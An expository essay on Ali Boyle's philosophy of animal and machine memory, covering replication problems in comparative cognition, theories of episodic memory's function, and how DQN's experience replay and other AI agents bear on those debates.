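Boyle had already written about another effect of this uncertainty while she was at CFI and Bonn. *Replication, Uncertainty and Progress in Comparative Cognition* (Boyle 2021) responds to Farrar and Ostojić, whose criticisms of the field had come up in the reading group. Boyle argues that when researchers repeat experiments to check whether the field's positive results are reliable, the repeats will often be as hard to interpret as the originals.

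Even in well-established sciences, repeating a result does not always settle a question. In 2011, physicists at CERN measured particles that seemed to travel faster than light, and got the same result when they repeated the experiment. They rightly suspected a mistake, because the theory that rules this out is so well supported, and they eventually found one. Failing to reproduce a result can be inconclusive too. One team of psychologists failed 15 times to reproduce blocking, a famous effect in learning, and still had no doubt that it was real.

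Those scientists could use strong theories to judge where the error probably lay, but researchers on animal minds usually have no such theories. Suppose one laboratory finds that its chimpanzees can work out what others are thinking, and a second runs the same test on different chimpanzees and finds no sign of the ability. The first result may have been a fluke, or the second laboratory may have missed a real ability. But if chimpanzees develop the ability only when they grow up among people, and only the first group did, both results could be correct. The second experiment would then not really have repeated the first, because the chimpanzees' upbringing differed in a way that affected the result.

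Success can also be ambiguous. If the first chimpanzees passed by following another animal's gaze, without understanding what it was thinking, a second group could pass the same way. Repeating the experiment would then show that the result was reliable, but not what caused it.

Boyle concludes that counting successful repeats is a poor way to judge whether the field is scientific. She prefers the philosopher Kristin Andrews's idea of progress as "calibration", in which researchers use a theory to interpret an experiment and then adjust the theory, their view of the animal, or both. Boyle adds that researchers often have several theories to adjust at once. She compares the work to assembling a puzzle, where one piece may mean little until others are in place. She wants the field to give more credit for inconclusive results and to discuss a wider range of explanations for them. She still supports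 repeating experiments and other reforms against bias.

The danger is that a researcher can explain away every failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Boyle's argument when discussing this problem. It also reports Halina's view that successful replications are already common in some areas, such as research on whether chimpanzees understand other minds. But it warns that the record may look better than it is if researchers blame failures on differences between experiments and leave disappointing results unpublished. In a survey of 210 researchers in the field, about 90% said replications were important, and almost 80% disagreed that there were enough.

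A later study of scrub jays shows how difficult the judgement can be. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, who was Boyle's colleague in the programme, tried to repeat the 1998 result and published their data in 2025, more than ten years after collecting them. They used pine nuts instead of peanuts, shortened the long delay to 76 hours, and added two trays in which the birds had hidden nothing. Only four of the 11 jays completed both tests. After 4 hours, all four went first to the worms. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms and two to the empty trays.

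Worsfold and colleagues conclude that the study makes them more confident in the earlier findings. Over the whole test, the birds searched most for worms after the short delay and most for nuts after the long one, but with so few birds these differences could easily be due to chance. The clearest support came from counting only precise pokes of the beak, which showed a statistically significant preference for the worm tray after the short delay. A sceptic could fairly call the study a failed replication, though a supporter could reply that the extra trays distracted the birds. Testing more jays would help show whether the pattern is real, but Zentall and the kind sceptics would still want to know what sort of memory produces it.

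## What did Boyle think AI could show about memory and minds?

Researchers may be able to switch off an artificial agent's memory for events without changing the rest of its mind, which they cannot do with a jay. In AIhub's *Interview with Ali Boyle* (May 2021), Boyle, then at CFI and Bonn, suggested that AI could help the study of minds in two ways.

One is to build agents with and without a particular ability and see what the ability adds. The other is to use Animal-AI to check the tests that psychologists give to animals. Suppose a programmer gave an agent a timer for each place where it had left food, but no record of any event, and the agent still passed the scrub jays' test. Passing would then be weaker evidence that the jays remember hiding their worms.

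She has mostly pursued the first idea, applying it to the question of what episodic memory is for, which she was already working on in 2018.

### What is episodic memory for?

If you know that a certain mushroom makes you ill, you can avoid it without remembering the evening you ate one. Other details of that evening, such as where everyone sat, seem even less useful to remember, because the same evening will never happen again. So it is not obvious why people have episodic memory (memory of particular events) as well as semantic memory (memory for facts).

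The most popular answer is simulationism, the view that episodic memory exists mainly to help us imagine future and hypothetical events. Someone nervous about a job interview can picture it by combining an office from one memory with a stern face from another. Simulationists point out that remembering and imagining use overlapping parts of the brain, and that similar brain damage impairs both. Memory also makes systematic mistakes, which would be less surprising in a system for building scenes than in one for keeping records.

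An older view is that we have episodic memory in order to remember. Boyle called the arguments against this view unsound in *Memory*, a talk she gave in 2018 while at Trinity Hall. In *Learning From the Past* (2019), she argued that episodic memory lets us learn from an event after it is over. For example, you might notice at a party that a couple hardly speak to each other, and think nothing of it. When you hear a month later that they have separated, you understand what you saw. You can do this only because you remembered a detail that seemed unimportant. Boyle argues that such learning helps with reasoning about the world, with skills and with social life.

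In *The mnemonic functions of episodic memory*, Boyle (2022) added that memories of events help us store and retrieve facts. She compared this to a mind palace, the technique of memorising a list by imagining each item in a different part of a familiar building. Similarly, a student may recall a word's meaning by thinking back to the lesson where she learned it.

Evidence from the brain does not show which of the two views is right, because a system that evolved for keeping records could also have become useful for imagining. Memory's mistakes do not show this either. In *Space, Time, and Memory*, edited by Nadel and Aronowitz (2025), the philosopher Ian Phillips points out that vision also has to fill in much missing information, and few people conclude from this that we do not really see the things around us.

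But Boyle's examples don't settle the question either. A simulationist can accept that memory sometimes helps us learn and still think its main benefit lies elsewhere. Comparing creatures that have episodic memory with creatures that lack it would help, but people who lose it through brain damage have usually lost other abilities as well, and researchers disagree about which animals have it.

### How experience replay works

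Boyle (2025), in *Experience Replay Algorithms and the Function of Episodic Memory*, argues that artificial agents offer a cleaner comparison. She wrote the chapter at LSE, but it develops the idea from her 2021 interview. Her main example is DQN, a program DeepMind introduced in 2015 that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the picture on the screen. It beat the previous best program on 43 of them, and on more than half it reached at least 75% of a professional games tester's score.

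DQN uses reinforcement learning, which itself drew on research into animal behaviour, as Roscow and colleagues (2021) point out. Simpler programs of this kind learn from each experience once and then discard it. DQN stores its experiences and trains on them again, in four steps:

1. **It makes a move.** The program estimates how much reward each possible move will eventually bring. It usually chooses the move with the highest estimate, but sometimes moves at random in order to explore.
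2. **It stores what happened.** The record, called a transition, contains the situation before the move, the move itself, the reward and the situation afterwards. The reward is the change in the game score. Each situation is a short sequence of four screenshots and the moves between them. When the store is full, the program deletes the oldest records.
3. **It draws a batch.** The program picks a small number of stored transitions at random.
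4. **It updates its estimates.** For each transition in the batch, it compares its old estimate of the move's value with what the record now suggests.

Suppose one record comes from Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a bouncing ball. The program moved its paddle left and scored 1 point. It currently values that move at 2, and it values the best move in the situation that followed at 5. Later rewards count for a little less than immediate ones, so it multiplies the 5 by a discount of 0.9. The new target for the move is

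1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5

The old estimate was therefore 3.5 too low. The program does not jump straight to 5.5, because a single experience can be misleading. With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes a tenth of the way:

2 + 0.1 × (5.5 − 2) = 2.35

In DQN a neural network produces the estimates, so in practice the program adjusts the network to bring its answer closer to the target.

The program may draw the same record again much later. If it has since found that the best next move is worth 8, the target rises to 1 + 0.9 × 8, or 8.2. It has then learned something new from an old experience, a little like the guest who hears about the couple's separation.

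Successive moments in a game are very similar, and a program that trains on them in order can get stuck with a poor strategy. Replay also avoids this problem, by drawing records at random. When DeepMind's researchers switched replay off, DQN's scores fell considerably, in some games to around a tenth of what they had been.

### What Boyle infers from DQN

Boyle argues that DQN's records resemble episodic memories in important ways. Each one combines information about how things were laid out, the order of events, what the agent did and how well it turned out.

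The records do not mark events as past, but Boyle does not think a memory has to. In the 2021 interview she distinguished thinking about time from being sensitive to it, as her stomach is when it rumbles a few hours after a meal. She thought a creature could have episodic memory without a concept of time.

DQN uses its records of particular events to build general knowledge about which moves work in which situations. Boyle compares the records to episodic memory and the general knowledge to semantic memory. If the comparison is right, the success of replay is some evidence that human episodic memory helps us acquire general knowledge quickly. At least, DQN shows that a store of particular events can be useful to a system that also has a more general memory. Boyle adds that nobody has used DQN to test the rival theories directly.

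Her more modest conclusion is convincing, but the comparison with semantic memory can be challenged. DQN learns that moving left is good in a certain situation, which is arguably closer to a habit than to knowing a fact. Psychologists usually classify habits separately from semantic memory. If so, DQN would support Boyle's 2019 claim that episodic memory helps with skills, but give less support to her claim about facts. It also cannot show that learning matters more than imagining, because DQN does not imagine the future.

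### Where the analogy fails

Boyle discusses several differences between DQN and biological memory. DQN keeps accurate records, whereas people reconstruct events from fragments and general knowledge, and may change a memory each time they recall it. DQN's records contain no sounds, smells or emotions. It replays experiences at random, while people are more likely to return to the important ones. It deletes its oldest records first, but an adult may remember a childhood birthday and forget last Tuesday's lunch. DQN uses its records only for training, whereas people often think back to an event when deciding what to do.

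She replies, drawing again on her argument about natural kinds, that a model can be useful without being exactly like the thing it represents, provided the two belong to the same kind in the respects that matter. DQN may be a good enough model for studying why any system would keep detailed records of events, but it would be a bad one for studying whether the mistakes in human memory are useful, because its records do not change. Boyle suggests adapting the algorithm to suit the question.

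AI researchers have already made some of these changes for their own reasons. Tom Schaul and colleagues built a version of DQN that mostly replays surprising experiences, where the gap between the old estimate and the target is large. In the Breakout example the gap was 3.5, so that record would be replayed more often than one with a gap of 0.1. This version learned faster than the original. Boyle takes the result as some evidence that forgetting is useful, since the neglected records are like memories a person still has but rarely recalls. Another study found that learning slowed when the store was too large or too small.

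Boyle also defended forgetting in a magazine article soon after moving to London. According to LSE's *Why AI must learn to forget* (2022), she argued that a machine that never forgot would be socially dangerous as well as inefficient. People often get on with each other by letting things go, and she worried about AI systems that indefinitely kept everything they came across about us.

### Do any machines have constructive memory?

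In 2021 Boyle was not convinced that any artificial agent had episodic memory. Biological memory is constructive, meaning it builds a plausible version of the past from stored pieces, and she knew of no agent that remembered this way. She added that she might be wrong and would love to know if she was.

Boyle and Blomkvist (2024), in *Elements of Episodic Memory*, describe several systems with constructive features, some of which already existed when Boyle gave the interview. Andrea Blomkvist was a postdoctoral researcher on Boyle's LSE project. One of the systems is iCub, a humanoid robot that had to build the tallest possible tower from blocks of different shapes. It had handled each block with only one other shape before, so it had to combine pieces of several past episodes to find the best solution.

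Another example is the agent in a 2020 paper by Zakharov, Fountas and Boyle's colleague Crosby. It stores surprising moments and skips predictable ones, so interesting events are closer together in its memory than they really were. As a result, it predicts more frequent rewards and explores more. In an environment where rewards were rare, it did better than agents with more accurate memories.

Boyle's doubt was already out of date in 2021 if constructive memory only has to select, recombine or fill in information. But she had asked for a memory that works much as ours does, and the review gives reasons to think that the memory of these systems still does not. For example, one program fills in the missing parts of a stored picture in a fixed left-to-right order, whereas people probably use their general expectations to work out what was most likely there.

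Boyle and Blomkvist therefore recommend the term "event memory" for what these machines have. Researchers cautiously describe the jays' memory as "episodic-like", while computer scientists freely use "episodic" for programs. A reader could easily think that a program's memory is more humanlike than a bird's.

### What does event memory help machines do?

The review finds that systems with event memory have done well at discovering good strategies, learning quickly, exploring, navigating, and acting now for a later reward. In Breakout, DQN learned to knock a tunnel through the bricks and let the ball bounce around behind them.

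Some of the fastest-learning AI programs decide what to do by searching their memories for similar situations and repeating whatever worked best. One such program learned to find a reward in a three-dimensional maze where rewards were so rare that none of the programs it was compared with learned a useful strategy. The weakness of this method is that a program may settle for an early success and never find something better. A similar program started well on 57 Atari games, but one that replayed surprising experiences eventually overtook it.

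An agent called TVT is perhaps the most interesting case for the dispute about memory's function. It had to fetch a key, spend time collecting small rewards, and then use the key to open a door with a coloured square behind it. After another interruption, it had to press the button of the same colour. The task resembles the "spoon test", which the psychologist Endel Tulving proposed for animals and children. To pass, they must pick up a tool they will need later in a different place.

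TVT probably does not imagine the future when it passes such a test, since it chooses its actions without simulating what will happen next. Boyle and Blomkvist conclude that memory for events could help a creature plan even if it cannot imagine the future. TVT is also a good example of Boyle's second use for AI, because it raises doubts about whether passing the spoon test is a sign of imagining the future.

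It is often hard to tell how much of a system's success comes from its memory. Dreamer-v3, which the programme's researchers also tested in Animal-AI, was the first agent to mine a diamond in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. The task takes twelve intermediate steps, most of which bring little reward. Dreamer-v3 stores past events, but it also differs from earlier agents in other ways. The best check is to remove only the memory and run the same agent again. Developers do this less often than they compare their agent with a rival.

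Zeng and colleagues designed a 2023 study with biological memory in mind. They gave navigation tasks to three agents. One consulted its memories when making decisions, one replayed them for training, and one had no memory of events. Both agents with memory did better than the one without. The agent that consulted its memories learned faster, but the one that replayed them did better in the end. The researchers suggested that the brain may use episodic memory in both ways.

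Boyle and Blomkvist call this a "how-possibly" explanation, because it shows how memory could work in animals without showing that it does work that way. They think providing such explanations is the main use of AI in memory research for now, and that researchers need to test these systems much more thoroughly before treating them as evidence about human memory. This is more cautious than the position in Boyle's chapter, where DQN's results already count as some evidence.

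### Boyle's later work at the LSE

Boyle leads a project at LSE that runs from September 2022 to August 2026, according to its page, *Episodic Memory*. Another member, Arieh Schwartz, has been studying what evidence would show that a language model had episodic memory.

In *Why might animals remember?*, Boyle and Brown (2025) survey the many functions researchers have proposed for episodic memory. They want psychologists to look for it where it would be useful to the animal, as Clayton did with food-hiding jays.

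In a newer paper, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming, Boyle and her co-author propose that an animal has episodic memory if it has a memory system with the same basic function as human episodic memory, meaning the most basic effect for which it evolved. In the same way, a fish's two-chambered heart is still a heart because it pumps blood. This makes the dispute about function more important, because if episodic memory is for learning, an animal could have it and still fail every test of imagining the future.

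In November 2025 Boyle discussed the dispute on the podcast Many Minds (2025), whose host, Kensy Cooperrider, had co-written the Atlas white paper. She proposed that episodic memory "fuels" semantic memory. The other guest, the philosopher Johannes Mahr, thinks episodic memory serves communication. On his view, if you remember that you saw something yourself and did not just hear about it, you know how firmly you can insist on it when someone disagrees.

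### General intelligence and self-aware machines

In the 2021 interview Boyle guessed that artificial general intelligence was "a way off". She thought general intelligence in animals depends on common sense, which lets them handle a wide range of problems that people find trivial but that were very hard for AI. She did not doubt that a machine could have common sense, but considered it a significant obstacle.

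This was a reasonable opinion when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Models can now solve many everyday problems that defeated GPT-3 and complete long pieces of skilled work. Boyle's guess is therefore a poor guide in 2026 to how far away AGI is, and she does not seem to have published a newer one.

Boyle thought that whether machines could be self-aware depended on what "self-aware" means. Some machines could already report on their own states, so they were self-aware in that limited sense. She thought machines were probably a long way from being conscious, or from being persons who can reflect and think of themselves as the same individual over time. She considered this view optimistic because creating such machines could be ethically hazardous.

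Since then, AI systems have begun to behave more as if they were self-aware. Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that a language model the company had just released sometimes seemed to act "as though it is aware that it is a tool". A model could act this way without being conscious, since it has learned from a huge amount of text, including descriptions of AI.

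Boyle briefly discussed consciousness again in her chapter on experience replay, where she wrote that "plausibly, no current AI systems are conscious". Schwitzgebel (2025) is less willing to judge, and argues in *AI & Consciousness* that no one, including experts, knows whether AI will soon be conscious. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) suggests making some progress despite this uncertainty by working out which features would indicate consciousness in AI according to each scientific theory, then looking for those features in particular systems.
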